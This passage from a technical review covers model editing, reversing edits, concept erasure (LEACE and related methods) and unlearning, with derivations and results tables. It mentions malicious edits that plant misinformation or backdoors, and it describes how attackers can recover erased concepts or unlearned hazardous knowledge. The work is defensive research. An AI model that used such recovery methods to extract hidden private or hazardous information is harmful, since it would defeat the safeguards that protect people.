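However, matching one token is a loose test of whether a fact has returned. For the prompt "Malha, in", the original GPT-J continued with "the state of São" and the repaired model with "the north of the country". Both start with "the", so the case counts as a success. The researchers also chose the best number of pieces by comparing results with the original model, which someone with only the edited model could not do.

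AlphaEdit's edits are much harder to trace and undo. The method for reading the new value from the weights was right for only 2% to 3% of them. To undo them, the researchers had to drop 475 pieces in GPT-2 XL, which restored 81% of the old outputs, and 2,162 in LLaMA 3 8B, which restored 64%. They attribute the difficulty to AlphaEdit's projection, which keeps the edit from standing out in the matrix. MEMIT edits were also harder to undo than ROME edits, with at most 55% restored in Qwen2.5-7B and 75% in Mistral 7B.

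An edit that is hard to find in the weights may not have removed the old answer. Without changing the weights, Baser and colleagues used a learned prefix to recover 80% of the original outputs from a GPT-2 XL model edited with AlphaEdit.

Dropping the leading pieces undoes every edit, including any that someone wants to keep. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to undo only chosen edits. They kept the leading pieces but gave each entry in the pieces' singular vectors a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the entry. They trained the gates so that, for the chosen facts, the model gives the answers it would give with all the leading pieces removed. A penalty discourages changes at every token except the last token of the subject.

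Jiang and colleagues made 100 ROME edits to GPT-2 XL and reversed 50 of them. On rephrased CounterFact prompts, 96% of the reversed facts matched the original model, and 74% of the other 50 kept their edited output. Simply dropping the leading pieces preserved only 21% of those other edits. The method worked less well for AlphaEdit on LLaMA 3 8B, where it restored 50% of the reversed facts and kept 57% of the other edits. One reason is that the gates learn from the cruder method of dropping pieces, so its errors limit how well they work.

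In the GPT-2 XL test, the edited model already matched the original on rephrased prompts for 21% of the chosen facts before any reversal. It matched for none of them on the prompts used for editing. Some of the matches on rephrased prompts may come from common first words, but others are probably cases where the edit did not carry over to the new wording.

Editing the chosen facts back was a strong alternative to the gates. On GPT-2 XL, doing this with AlphaEdit restored 85% of the chosen CounterFact facts and kept 85% of the other edits. On zsRE, however, it kept only 47% of the other edits, compared with 77% for the gates. Both approaches need a list of the edits to undo. In practice, a separate detection method would have to supply that list, and Jiang and colleagues did not test how detection errors would affect the result.

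### Reversibility as a merit

Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026), in *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*, call a model reversible if it behaves much as it did originally once a second edit has undone the first. The second edit swaps the old and new values. In GPT-2 XL edited with ROME, the second edit made the original value more probable again on 99.9% of the main prompts and 96.1% of the paraphrases. The score on neighbouring facts rose from 75.6% after the first edit to 78.4% after the second.

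Caddeo and colleagues also measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. It hardly changed in the typical case. But in 0.4% of the ROME trials on GPT-2 XL, the model collapsed. In one case, perplexity reached about 80,000 times its original level after the first edit. They saw no collapses with MEMIT.

The second edit supplies the old value, so restoring it this way is not evidence that it survived the first edit. The same procedure could install a third value that the model had never held. The study shows that a model usually remains in good enough condition to be edited back, but it provides little evidence about what the first edit left behind.

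The stronger evidence comes from the learned prefix and from dropping the leading pieces, since neither method is given the old answers to the facts it is tested on. Both recover the original output in most cases for most of the models tested. An edit therefore usually adds a stronger answer and leaves the old one elsewhere in the model. This conclusion applies to open models of up to about 8 billion parameters and mostly to short factual answers. A failed recovery does not show that the old value is gone, because a better method might still find it.

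Being able to recover the old value is sometimes an advantage. Caddeo and colleagues compare a model to a database, where users expect to be able to undo a mistaken update. If a developer had changed the model's answer for the prime minister because of a false report, they would want to restore the original answer, Keir Starmer. Jiang and colleagues are more concerned with malicious edits, which can plant misinformation or a backdoor in a model that other people then download. Restoring the original answers without needing the original weights is a defence against such edits.

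Traces of the old value in an edited model matter most to people who received the model from somebody else. A developer who kept the original weights can undo the edit by reloading them. People who have only the edited model can use the traces to repair a malicious edit, or to recover private information that the edit was meant to hide, such as a woman's address.

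## Removing a concept from representations: what concept erasure guarantees

An edit leaves traces of the old value because its objective has no term for that value. Concept erasure aims to remove the old information, and some classes of predictor provably can no longer recover it from the transformed vectors.

An eraser can only be fitted to a concept that varies across inputs. One woman's address is a single fixed value, so an eraser can't be fitted to it. A developer could fit one to vectors representing thousands of people, each labelled as living north or south of the river, but it would then remove that information for all of them.

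### From biased word vectors to causal tests

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) traces concept erasure to a 2016 study on bias by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who tried to remove gender from word embeddings, vectors that each represent a single word. Early methods found a direction that carried the concept and projected it out, but a classifier trained on what remained could often still detect the concept.

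INLP (Iterative Nullspace Projection), which Shauli Ravfogel and co-workers introduced in 2020, trains a linear classifier to predict the concept and projects the vectors onto the directions that the classifier does not use. It then repeats both steps, training a new classifier on the projected vectors each time. R-LACE, from 2022, instead trains a linear predictor and the projection against each other. The predictor learns to predict the concept from the projected vectors, while an optimiser adjusts the projection to make this as hard as possible.

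In 2021, Elazar and co-workers used erasure to find out whether a model uses the information that a probe detects. Their method, amnesic probing, removes a concept from a model's vectors and measures how much the model's predictions get worse. The result is reliable only if the eraser removes little besides the concept.

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) repeated this experiment on BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, with part of speech as the concept. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 of the 768 dimensions at a layer, and a classifier could still predict part of speech better than always guessing the most common one. The damage to the model's predictions was greatest at layer 6. The paper's own method, also called LEACE, removed only 17 dimensions, and the damage was greatest at layer 11. The INLP result is weak evidence about where BERT uses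 part of speech, because it mixes the effect of losing the concept with that of losing hundreds of other dimensions.

### Guardedness and equal means

Let X be a model's vector and Z the concept. A vector guards a concept against a class of predictors V if no predictor in V does better with the vector than by ignoring it. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, define this with a version of mutual information that counts only what predictors in V can use:

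I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X)

H_V(Z | X) is the lowest cross-entropy a predictor in V can reach when it sees X, and H_V(Z) is the lowest it can reach without X. Cross-entropy is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the predictor assigns to the correct label. The concept is guarded to within ε if the difference I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X) is less than ε. If V contains every possible predictor, I_V(X → Z) is ordinary mutual information.

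For a smaller class, the two measures can differ by the maximum possible amount. In the earlier example, where a vector's two entries match for people in the north, the mutual information is one bit, but I_V for logistic regression is zero.

Belrose and colleagues work with affine predictors, which multiply the vector by a matrix and add a constant. They say that X linearly guards Z if no affine predictor beats the best constant under any convex loss, a family that includes cross-entropy and squared error. Their main theorem is that this holds exactly when the average vector is the same in every class:

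E[X | Z = i] = E[X] for every class i

This is the same as saying that every entry of X has zero covariance with the label, Σ_XZ = Cov(X, Z) = 0.

If all classes have the same mean representation, no affine predictor of the class can have a lower average loss than the best constant prediction, provided the loss is convex. By Jensen's inequality, a predictor's average loss on a class is at least the loss of its average prediction for that class. An affine predictor's average prediction for a class is its prediction at the class mean. When the means are equal, this prediction is the same for every class, so always making it gives an average loss at least as low as the predictor's.

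Equal means are also necessary, which is easiest to see with two classes. Let p be the probability that Z = 1, and start from a logistic regression that ignores X and always predicts p. The derivative of its average cross-entropy with respect to the weights on X is

E[(p − Z)X] = pE[X] − E[ZX] = −Cov(X, Z)

If the covariance between X and Z is not zero, a small change in the weights lowers the loss, so the vector helps predict Z. Since E[ZX] = pE[X | Z = 1], the covariance is zero only when the class means are equal.

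### The smallest change that is enough

If an eraser has the form r(x) = Ax + b, the covariance of its output with the concept is AΣ_XZ, so the eraser achieves linear guardedness exactly when AΣ_XZ = 0. Setting A = 0 meets this condition, but it maps every vector to b, which would make the model useless.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) picks the affine eraser that meets the condition with the smallest average squared change, E‖r(X) − X‖². The solution has a closed form:

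r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the mean of X. W is a whitening matrix, not a weight matrix of the model. It transforms the vectors so that the directions in which they vary are uncorrelated and have variance one. P is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of WΣ_XZ, the whitened directions that correlate with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. LEACE thus subtracts the part of the vector that correlates with the concept.

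To see why no smaller change is enough, choose axes in the whitened space so that only the first ℓ coordinates u₁, …, u_ℓ correlate with the concept. Each entry of the original vector is a fixed mixture of the whitened coordinates:

xᵢ − μᵢ = Σⱼ cᵢⱼuⱼ

An eraser replaces the coefficients cᵢⱼ with new ones aᵢⱼ. Because the uⱼ are uncorrelated and have variance one, the average squared change to entry i is Σⱼ(aᵢⱼ − cᵢⱼ)². Guardedness requires aᵢⱼ = 0 for the first ℓ coordinates but allows the other coefficients to stay the same. LEACE leaves those unchanged, so they add nothing to the sum. This minimizes the average squared change to each entry separately, so it also minimizes the total however the entries are weighted.

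Deleting the direction Σ_XZ usually changes the representation more than LEACE does. Suppose x₁ and the concept Z are independent, each is +1 or −1 at random, and x₂ = x₁ + Z. Only x₂ covaries with Z. Deletion replaces x₂ with zero, for an average squared change of 2. LEACE replaces x₂ with x₁, the part that is independent of Z, for an average squared change of 1.

Fitting LEACE requires labelled examples, but applying it requires only the vector. Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT vectors of short biographies and found that, with a small change to the vectors, logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance. R-LACE came close but took about a hundred times as long, and INLP did not reach chance. After LEACE, a classifier's accuracy at predicting each person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

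For each profession, they also measured the gap between how often the classifier named it correctly for men and for women. The root mean square of this gap across professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose again to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the erased vectors.

### An example with four points

Suppose there are four equally likely vectors:

- Class 0 contains (0, −1) and (0, 1).
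- Class 1 contains (2, −3) and (2, 3).

The class means are (0, 0) and (2, 0), and the overall mean μ is (1, 0). The first coordinate has variance 1, the second has variance 5, and they are uncorrelated. The covariance with the label is Σ_XZ = (½, 0). This gives

W = [[1, 0], [0, 1/√5]], WΣ_XZ = (½, 0), P = [[1, 0], [0, 0]]

and therefore

r(x) = (x₁, x₂) − (x₁ − 1, 0) = (1, x₂)

LEACE sets every first coordinate to 1 and leaves the second unchanged. Both class means are now (1, 0), so under a convex loss, no affine predictor has a lower loss than the best constant one. But the rule "class 1 if |x₂| is greater than 2" recovers every label, and the mutual information between the vector and the class is still one bit.

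Even a single threshold, "class 1 if x₂ is greater than 2", gets three of the four right, while a constant guess gets two. This linear rule does not contradict the theorem, which limits how low the loss can go and not the number of right answers, so an attacker who only wants the labels can still use it. A logistic regression with the score x₂ − 2 has this threshold. It gives the point (1, −3) less than a 1% chance of belonging to class 1, and this one mistake adds a loss of 7.2 bits. Its average cross-entropy is about 2.05 bits, compared with 1 bit for always predicting one half.

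Accuracy can be much higher. Suppose class 0 has 100 points at 0, and class 1 has 99 points at 1 and one point at −99. Both means are 0, so the data already satisfy linear guardedness and LEACE changes nothing. A threshold at ½ still classifies 199 of the 200 points correctly.

Ravfogel and colleagues also point out that a representation can be approximately guarded even when a predictor recovers the label perfectly. A predictor that always gives the right label a probability just above one half has perfect accuracy, but almost the same loss as a coin toss. They therefore define a separate form of guardedness based on accuracy, which is the form needed to measure, for example, how many people's addresses an attacker could guess.

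### What later layers can recover

The vector in a language model next goes into layers that are not linear. Take the four erased points and a feed-forward layer with the common function σ(t) = max(t, 0). Two neurons are enough to compute

σ(x₂ − 2) + σ(−x₂ − 2)

This is 1 for both points in class 1 and 0 for both in class 0. A linear probe one layer after the eraser could again predict the class perfectly.

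Belrose and colleagues deal with this by erasing the concept at every layer, which they call concept scrubbing. They fit the erasers in order, each on vectors changed by the earlier ones, because an eraser fitted to the original model may no longer work once earlier layers change. Removing part-of-speech information from LLaMA 7B in this way raised its loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing random subspaces of the same size left the loss at 0.69, so the model relies on this information. They had not tried much narrower concepts, so we can infer little from the experiment about the effect of scrubbing a small topic.

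A classifier built on the erased vectors can also leak the concept, even if it has no hidden layers. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that such a classifier cannot leak the concept if it has only two classes and its predicted probabilities take only two values. The proof does not extend to more classes, because choosing the highest of several scores is not a linear operation.

In the earlier example, the vector has two entries of +1 or −1, and matching entries mean north. A classifier with four classes, one for each quadrant, can use the weights α(1, 1), α(−1, 1), α(−1, −1) and α(1, −1). With α = 3, it gives the vector (1, 1) a probability above 99% for its own quadrant. Someone who sees only the predicted class then knows whether the entries match, and therefore the side of the river.

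To test this on real vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues guarded gender in the biographies with R-LACE and trained classifiers specifically to leak it. Classifiers with four to eight classes recovered almost all the gender information. Ordinary classifiers that chose between two professions leaked far less gender information than the original vectors contained. The results for many classes show what an adversary could build, but not how much a typical classifier leaks.

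### The price of removing everything

One way to rule out all these readers is to require zero mutual information between the erased vector and the concept. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* works out how much else can survive. Write R = r(X) for the erased vector. Since the eraser sees only X,

I(R; X) = I(R; Z) + I(R; X | Z)

Perfect erasure makes the first term on the right zero, so

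I(R; X) = I(R; X | Z) ≤ H(X | Z)

After perfect erasure, a vector can hold at most as much information about the original as the uncertainty that remains about the original once the concept is known. In the four-point example, the original vector carries 2 bits, and 1 bit remains uncertain once the class is known. LEACE keeps both bits, including the one that identifies the class. A perfect eraser could map (0, −1) and (2, −3) to one output, and (0, 1) and (2, 3) to another. This would preserve the sign of x₂ and remove all information about the class, leaving 1 bit, the most the bound allows.

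This works because the two classes' distributions differ only in the names of the points. When they differ in other ways, the paper's method still erases the concept perfectly by choosing outputs partly at random, but it does not reach the bound.

The theory also assumes that there are finitely many possible vectors, that no vector occurs in more than one class, and that the frequency of each vector is known. With real embeddings, the researchers had to estimate the distributions from samples, so the proof of perfect erasure no longer applies. Their method still leaked less than the alternatives when it removed gender from word vectors and religion from OpenAI text embeddings.

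Mutual information can also overstate how much usable information survives erasure. It stays the same under any one-to-one relabelling of the vectors, but a model's later layers would probably fail if they received one sentence's vector in place of another's.

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no general method can hide a concept from every nonlinear predictor without heavy damage to the rest of the vector, unless it draws on detailed knowledge of how the data are generated. In the worst case, a vector could hold the concept in encrypted form, and an eraser would have to find it without the key.

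### Nonlinear erasure in practice

Nonlinear predictors can still recover much of a concept from real vectors after linear erasure. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, applied LEACE to image vectors of faces from the CelebA dataset. They measured how well predictors recovered the erased attribute using AUROC, the chance that a random image with the attribute gets a higher score than a random image without it, so 0.5 is guessing. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the images used to fit the eraser. On new images, where LEACE's guarantee holds only approximately, linear predictors averaged 0.54 to 0.55 depending on the image model, while small neural networks averaged 0.86 to 0.90.

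Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, try to remove what such networks find without wrecking the vectors. They start from the hypothesis that the vectors a model produces for natural inputs lie close to a curved surface of much lower dimension than the full space, and that moving a vector off this surface damages its other information. MANCE repeats three steps:

1. It uses a small neural network, trained to predict the concept, to find the direction in which each vector's prediction changes fastest.
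2. It finds the nearest unedited vectors and keeps only the part of that direction along which those neighbours vary.
3. It moves the vector a short way, limited by the distance to the neighbours, to weaken the prediction.

Every eight rounds, it trains a new network on the edited vectors, because a new one may find signal that the last one missed.

The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then a projection that removes the largest differences in spread between the classes. In the four-point example, this projection would delete the second coordinate and leave four identical points, removing all other information along with the concept.

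Avitan and colleagues tested 13 language models of up to 27 billion parameters on three concepts: gender, safety and sycophancy. They then trained a new network to predict the concept and recorded how much more accurate it was than always guessing the most common class. The table shows results when accuracy on a related concept that should survive, such as profession, was allowed to fall by at most three percentage points.

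| Method | Average leakage, percentage points | Cases at chance, out of 39 |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.6 | 5 |
| INLP | 13.8 | 7 |
| IGBP, a nonlinear method | 9.4 | 4 |
| Obliviator, a nonlinear method | 4.0 | 13 |
| MANCE++ | 0.0 | 32 |

MANCE++ stayed within the damage limit in 37 of the 39 cases, and its average covers only those 37. A version that took similar steps without staying close to the surface left 9.8 points, which supports the hypothesis about damage.

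Zero leakage here means that one type of network, with a single hidden layer of 128 units and 200 training steps, did not detect the concept. A larger network or more training data might still reveal it. Avitan and colleagues state that their results are measurements, not guarantees. For the iterative methods, they chose the round with the least leakage, apparently on the same test examples used for the reported scores. This probably makes those methods look somewhat better relative to LEACE, which has only one round.

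### Leakage within groups

Even when a vector has zero mutual information with a concept, it can still give information about that concept to someone who already knows another label. He and colleagues call this added information conditional leakage. In their example, W and Z are independent coin tosses, and a vector records only whether they differ. The vector alone contains no information about Z, but anyone who also knows W can work out Z exactly.

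With linear erasure, some conditional leakage is unavoidable when the label and the concept go together. Let W be a label with two values that splits the data into groups 0 and 1, and let q be the share in group 1. Then

Cov(X, Z) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here c₀ and c₁ are the covariances between the vector and the concept within each group, ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the shares of each group that have the concept, and μ₀ and μ₁ are the groups' mean vectors. LEACE makes the left side zero. If the groups still differ in both mean and share, the last term is not zero, so c₀ and c₁ cannot both be zero. When the shares differ, the eraser must therefore either remove the linear signal for W or leave a linear trace of Z in at least one group.

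He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The useful label was a collapsed lung, and the concept to hide was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals that the patient has had treatment. Among images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one.

After LEACE, an attacker could still learn more about the tube from the vectors than the diagnosis gives away. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the attacker's AUROC was 0.771, down from 0.870 before the erasure. A simple audit would miss this because an attacker who saw only the vectors reached an overall AUROC of 0.804, which is below the 0.886 anyone could reach from the diagnosis alone.

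The erasure also made the vectors less useful. The AUROC of a linear detector for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731. He and colleagues therefore removed c₀ and c₁ instead of the overall covariance. The detector's AUROC was then 0.865, and leakage within each diagnosis stayed about the same, at 0.767. This variant deliberately keeps the link between tube and diagnosis, and neither eraser stops nonlinear attackers.

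The medical evidence comes from one hospital and one pair of labels, and each test set had only 34 images with a tube but no collapsed lung. On 85 pairs of facial attributes, most only weakly linked, the variant's advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

The same arithmetic may explain the result on the biographies. Professions differ in their share of women, and Belrose and colleagues measured the gap between men and women within a profession. If the erased vectors still separate the professions linearly, they probably have to keep some difference between men and women within professions, which a retrained classifier can detect.

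### Leaving the eraser out

All these erasers act on activations at a chosen layer and leave the weights before it unchanged. Removing the eraser therefore restores the concept completely, without any training or search for hidden traces.

The developer could make the eraser harder to delete by multiplying it into the weight matrices that take the vector as input. But the earlier layers would still produce the unerased vector, and anyone with the weights could read it there. Concept scrubbing has the same weakness at every layer, because unchanged weights produce the vector that each eraser modifies.

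An eraser can therefore protect vectors that a hospital shares after removing the concept from them, or a chatbot whose weights stay on the developer's servers, to the extent that its guarantee covers the likely attackers.

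## Removing knowledge from the weights: the standard and the methods

Unlearning changes the weights, so an attacker who has them cannot leave the change out, as they could with LEACE. But it is harder to say when unlearning has succeeded.

### When a fact is gone

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by asking what would have happened if the fact had been different. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization (WHO) in 1948. Suppose someone trained the same model in a world where the year was 1949, then applied the same unlearning procedure. If the procedure removes the fact, the final weights in the two worlds should differ only because of randomness in training.

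Let Y be the answer, θ the weights after training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The procedure fully removes the fact if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

When this holds, no method of extracting the answer from the weights does better than guessing, so the standard is stricter than guardedness.

The definition fits only facts that people cannot guess from other knowledge. Suppose a developer wants to remove the fact that a woman speaks French, and the model's weights also encode that she grew up in Lyon. In a world where she spoke Portuguese, she would probably have grown up somewhere else, and the weights would encode that place instead. The weights would then differ between the two worlds even if the procedure had removed every statement about her language. To bring the mutual information to zero, the developer would have to remove her home town as well. The WHO question avoids this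 problem because general knowledge is of little help in choosing between 1948 and 1949.

The definition also does not require the model to remain useful. Setting every weight to zero would satisfy it, so a developer has to test separately whether the model keeps its other knowledge. No one can compute the mutual information for a real model, because that would require training the model many times in both worlds. Deeb and Roger estimate the mutual information by retraining the changed model on some of the removed facts and testing it on others.

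They acknowledge that safety may not require removal, since making the information very hard to reach could be enough. They still prefer the stricter standard because people tend to overestimate how hard hidden information is to reach.

### Comparing with a model that never learned the fact

Another standard is that the unlearned model should resemble a reference model, trained in the same way but without the data in question. This standard can handle facts that people can guess, because if the reference model guesses that the woman speaks French, the unlearned model is allowed to guess it too. The drawback is that the reference model has to be trained, and a developer who could afford to retrain a large model without the data would not need unlearning.

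The reference model also shows what is wrong with gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method. Ordinary training lowers the loss on a text, L = −log p, where p is the probability of the right token. Gradient ascent moves the weights in the opposite direction:

θ ← θ + η∇L_forget

Here η is the step size and L_forget is the loss on the text to be forgotten. The method has no natural stopping point because the loss rises without limit as the answer's probability p approaches zero. The derivative of the loss with respect to the answer's score has size 1 − p, so the method pushes the score down hardest when the answer is already improbable.

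Gradient difference adds ordinary training on text that the model should keep:

L_GD = −L_forget + αL_retain

With α = 0, this is gradient ascent. A larger α protects other knowledge better, but it doesn't set a target for the forgotten fact.

Suppose a model that hasn't learned the WHO's founding year gives 1948 and 1949 a probability of 50% each. Its loss on the correct year, 1948, is 0.69, using natural logarithms. After learning the fact, the model gives 1948 a probability of 99%, and the loss is 0.01. If gradient ascent then pushes that probability down to 0.1%, the loss is 6.9, ten times what it was before the model learned the fact. Anyone who knows how the developer changed the model can find the answer by looking for the year with an unusually low probability.

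Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, measured this difference with made-up facts. They trained small open models, of up to 1.7 billion parameters, on one set of facts to forget and another to keep. They made the reference model by repeating the training without the facts to forget. They included facts to keep so that a developer couldn't pass the test by going back to the original model, because doing so would lose those facts too.

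They compared gradient ascent and a related method, negative preference optimisation, with two methods that aim to restore the earlier state:

- KL reversion trains the model to match the original model's predictions on the facts to forget and its own current predictions on the facts to keep.
- Task-vector negation trains a copy of the original model on only the facts to forget. It then subtracts a multiple of the resulting weight change from the model that knows both sets.

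At similar levels of forgetting, the restoration methods ended at a KL divergence of about 2 to 4 from the reference model, while gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation ended at about 5 to 7. Both of the latter raised the loss on the forgotten facts far above the reference model's level and made the model memorise the retained facts much more strongly than the reference model did. On TOFU, a test set about invented authors, the KL divergence was about 0.1 for restoration and 0.7 to 1.2 for the other methods.

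These distances show that raising the loss is different from returning to the earlier state, but they are a poor guide to which method removes knowledge, because a model can match the reference on familiar wordings and still retain the facts. Yang and Yeung measured the distances on wordings from the models' training. When they tested new wordings, models that looked close enough to the reference still had a loss on the forgotten facts that was, on average, 2.82 nats (units of loss based on the natural logarithm) lower than if they had never learned those facts.

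KL reversion did especially badly on a stricter test, even though it is designed to restore the model's earlier state. The test used new wordings and also checked retained knowledge and how the model behaved after relearning the forgotten facts. Only 38 of 820 unlearned models passed. None of them came from KL reversion, while about 4% of the models made with task-vector negation, gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation passed.

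The reference model also varies between training runs. When Yang and Yeung retrained it from independent random draws, the difference was at most 0.93 nats for 90% of the facts in the typical model family, and at most 2.92 nats in the noisiest. Requiring a strict match would therefore reject some models that had never seen the facts.

Outputs can also be made similar without removing the facts. Yang and Yeung subtracted a fixed amount from the scores of the answer tokens in models that still contained the facts. In 12 of 45 cases, these models passed every test that did not involve further training.

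### Innocence, seamlessness and specificity

Most developers have no reference model, so they need criteria that they can check on the changed model alone. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, propose three alongside their own method, ELM (Erasure of Language Memory):

- Innocence means that the model shows no knowledge of the removed topic. They test it with multiple-choice questions and linear probes.
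- Seamlessness means that the model still writes fluent text when asked about the topic. They have another model score the text.
- Specificity means that the model keeps its other abilities, which they check with general benchmarks.

They also test resistance to adversarial prompts. A good reference model would meet all three criteria if the topic was hard to guess. But meeting them doesn't show that a model matches the reference, because its weights can keep knowledge that neither the questions nor a linear probe bring out. Deeb and Roger point to models changed with RMU, on which probes score poorly even though people have found prompts that recover the knowledge.

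RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) also shows why seamlessness matters. Li and co-workers introduced it in 2024 together with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge in areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity. RMU picks a random direction u and trains a few layers to minimise

‖h(x_forget) − cu‖² + α‖h(x_retain) − h₀(x_retain)‖²

The vector h is the representation at a chosen layer, h₀ is the same vector in the original model, and c sets the length of the random target. On text about the unwanted topic, the first term replaces the model's representation with something close to a fixed, meaningless vector. Later layers cannot use this vector, so the model may produce gibberish. The second term keeps representations of other text as they were in the original model. The method has no step for finding or removing the facts in the later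 layers.

ELM gives the model a target for what it should write instead. It uses the model's own predictions after two different introductions to a text. One introduction, c₋, presents the text as the work of an expert on the topic, and the other, c₊, presents it as the work of a novice. ELM then trains the model towards the distribution

P_erased(x) ∝ P(x) · [P(x | c₊) / P(x | c₋)]^η

This raises the probability of tokens that a novice is more likely to write and lowers the probability of tokens that an expert is more likely to write. The exponent η sets the strength of this shift.

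In the WHO example, suppose the model gives 1948 a probability of 90% without an introduction and as an expert, but 50% as a novice. With η = 1, the target for 1948 is 0.9 × (0.5/0.9), and the target for 1949 is 0.1 × (0.5/0.1). Both equal 50%, which is what a model that never learned the date might predict. With η = 2, the target for 1948 falls to 10% and that for 1949 rises to 90%, so the model would confidently give the wrong year. ELM can therefore overshoot as gradient ascent does, although it has a fixed end point. Even with a well-chosen η, the target is the model's imitation of a novice, which may differ from what a model without the knowledge would write.

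The full loss has up to three terms. The first moves predictions on the unwanted text towards P_erased, and the second keeps predictions on other text unchanged. The third trains the model on continuations sampled from P_erased, so that it learns to continue fluently. Gandikota and colleagues apply the changes through LoRA additions to the early layers. Without the second term, Zephyr-7B scored 23.6% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test with four options per question, so it did no better than guessing. The third term was important for Zephyr-7B but unnecessary for models with 32 and 70 billion parameters.

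The table compares ELM with RMU. The first three columns of figures show accuracy in per cent, and random guessing would score 25. The last column shows the perplexity that another model assigns to text written about the removed topic, so a lower number means more fluent text.

| Model | Method | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 | 6.0 |
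| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 30.5 | 27.3 | 57.5 | 24.8 |
| Zephyr-7B | ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 10.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B, instruction-tuned | None | 71.3 | 46.7 | 63.7 | 3.6 |
| LLaMA 3 8B, instruction-tuned | RMU | 46.2 | 31.9 | 56.5 | 3.0 |
| LLaMA 3 8B, instruction-tuned | ELM | 32.2 | 27.2 | 61.6 | 7.4 |

ELM and RMU removed about the same amount of knowledge from Zephyr-7B, but the text generated after ELM was much more fluent. Gandikota and colleagues claim that ELM produces more fluent text in general, but on the LLaMA model RMU had the lower perplexity. This may be because RMU removed much less knowledge there, and a model that retains knowledge of a topic can still generate normal text about it. Perplexity is also a crude measure, since repetitive text can have low perplexity. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that text generated after ELM is sometimes fluent without making sense, and that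 the method lowers scores on neighbouring topics.

### Why removing uranium is more than editing facts about it

ELM and RMU act on whole topics, while an edit acts on one triple at a time. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) uses uranium as an example. To remove knowledge of uranium by editing, a developer would have to list every relation involving it that the model encodes and change each one.

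Such a list would be hard to complete. It would need facts about uranium itself, such as its atomic number and ores, but also facts in which uranium is the object, such as what a certain reactor uses as fuel. Because those facts have other subjects, a method like ROME would need a different key for each. Any fact missing from the list would stay in the model. Each edit also needs a new value, so a long list of edits would store many false claims about uranium in the model, whereas a reference model would contain none.

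A topic has no exact boundary, unlike a list of triples, which at least settles what to change. If a developer removes knowledge of uranium, for example, should the model still know how a nuclear power station works? The answer depends on the texts or internal features that the developer uses to represent the topic.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues represent a topic by directions in the feed-forward weights. Their method, PISCES, edits the columns of W₂, the second feed-forward matrix. One column often contributes to several unrelated topics, so deleting whole columns would do too much damage. They therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to write a vector as a sum of a few features from a very large collection. PISCES then works in four steps:

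1. It converts each feature into scores for words and selects those whose highest- or lowest-scoring words belong mainly to the topic. A person checks the selection.
2. It breaks every column of W₂ into features and picks the columns in which a selected feature is strong, compared with that feature's maximum over all columns.
3. In those columns, it replaces the strength of the selected feature with a negative number.
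4. It adds the features back together and puts the new columns into the model.

For example, suppose a column equals 3h + 2g, where h is a feature for Harry Potter and g is a feature for something else. If the greatest strength of h in any column is 4, PISCES can change this column to −4h + 2g. The g term is unchanged, but the layer now suppresses h where it used to promote it. A model never trained on the books would probably not suppress h, so PISCES, like gradient ascent, can do more than remove the knowledge.

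Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the method on eleven topics, including uranium, golf and Harry Potter, with 50 open questions about each. They then trained the changed models on texts about the removed topic, leaving out any text that contained an answer to the test questions. Every figure in the table is a percentage of the original model's score. "Nearby topics" refers to questions such as those about *The Lord of the Rings* after Harry Potter was removed.

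| Model | Method | Removed topic | Nearby topics | MMLU | Removed topic after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 57.0 | 79.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |
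| LLaMA 3.1 8B | AlphaEdit | 73.6 | 77.2 | 80.7 | 102.3 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

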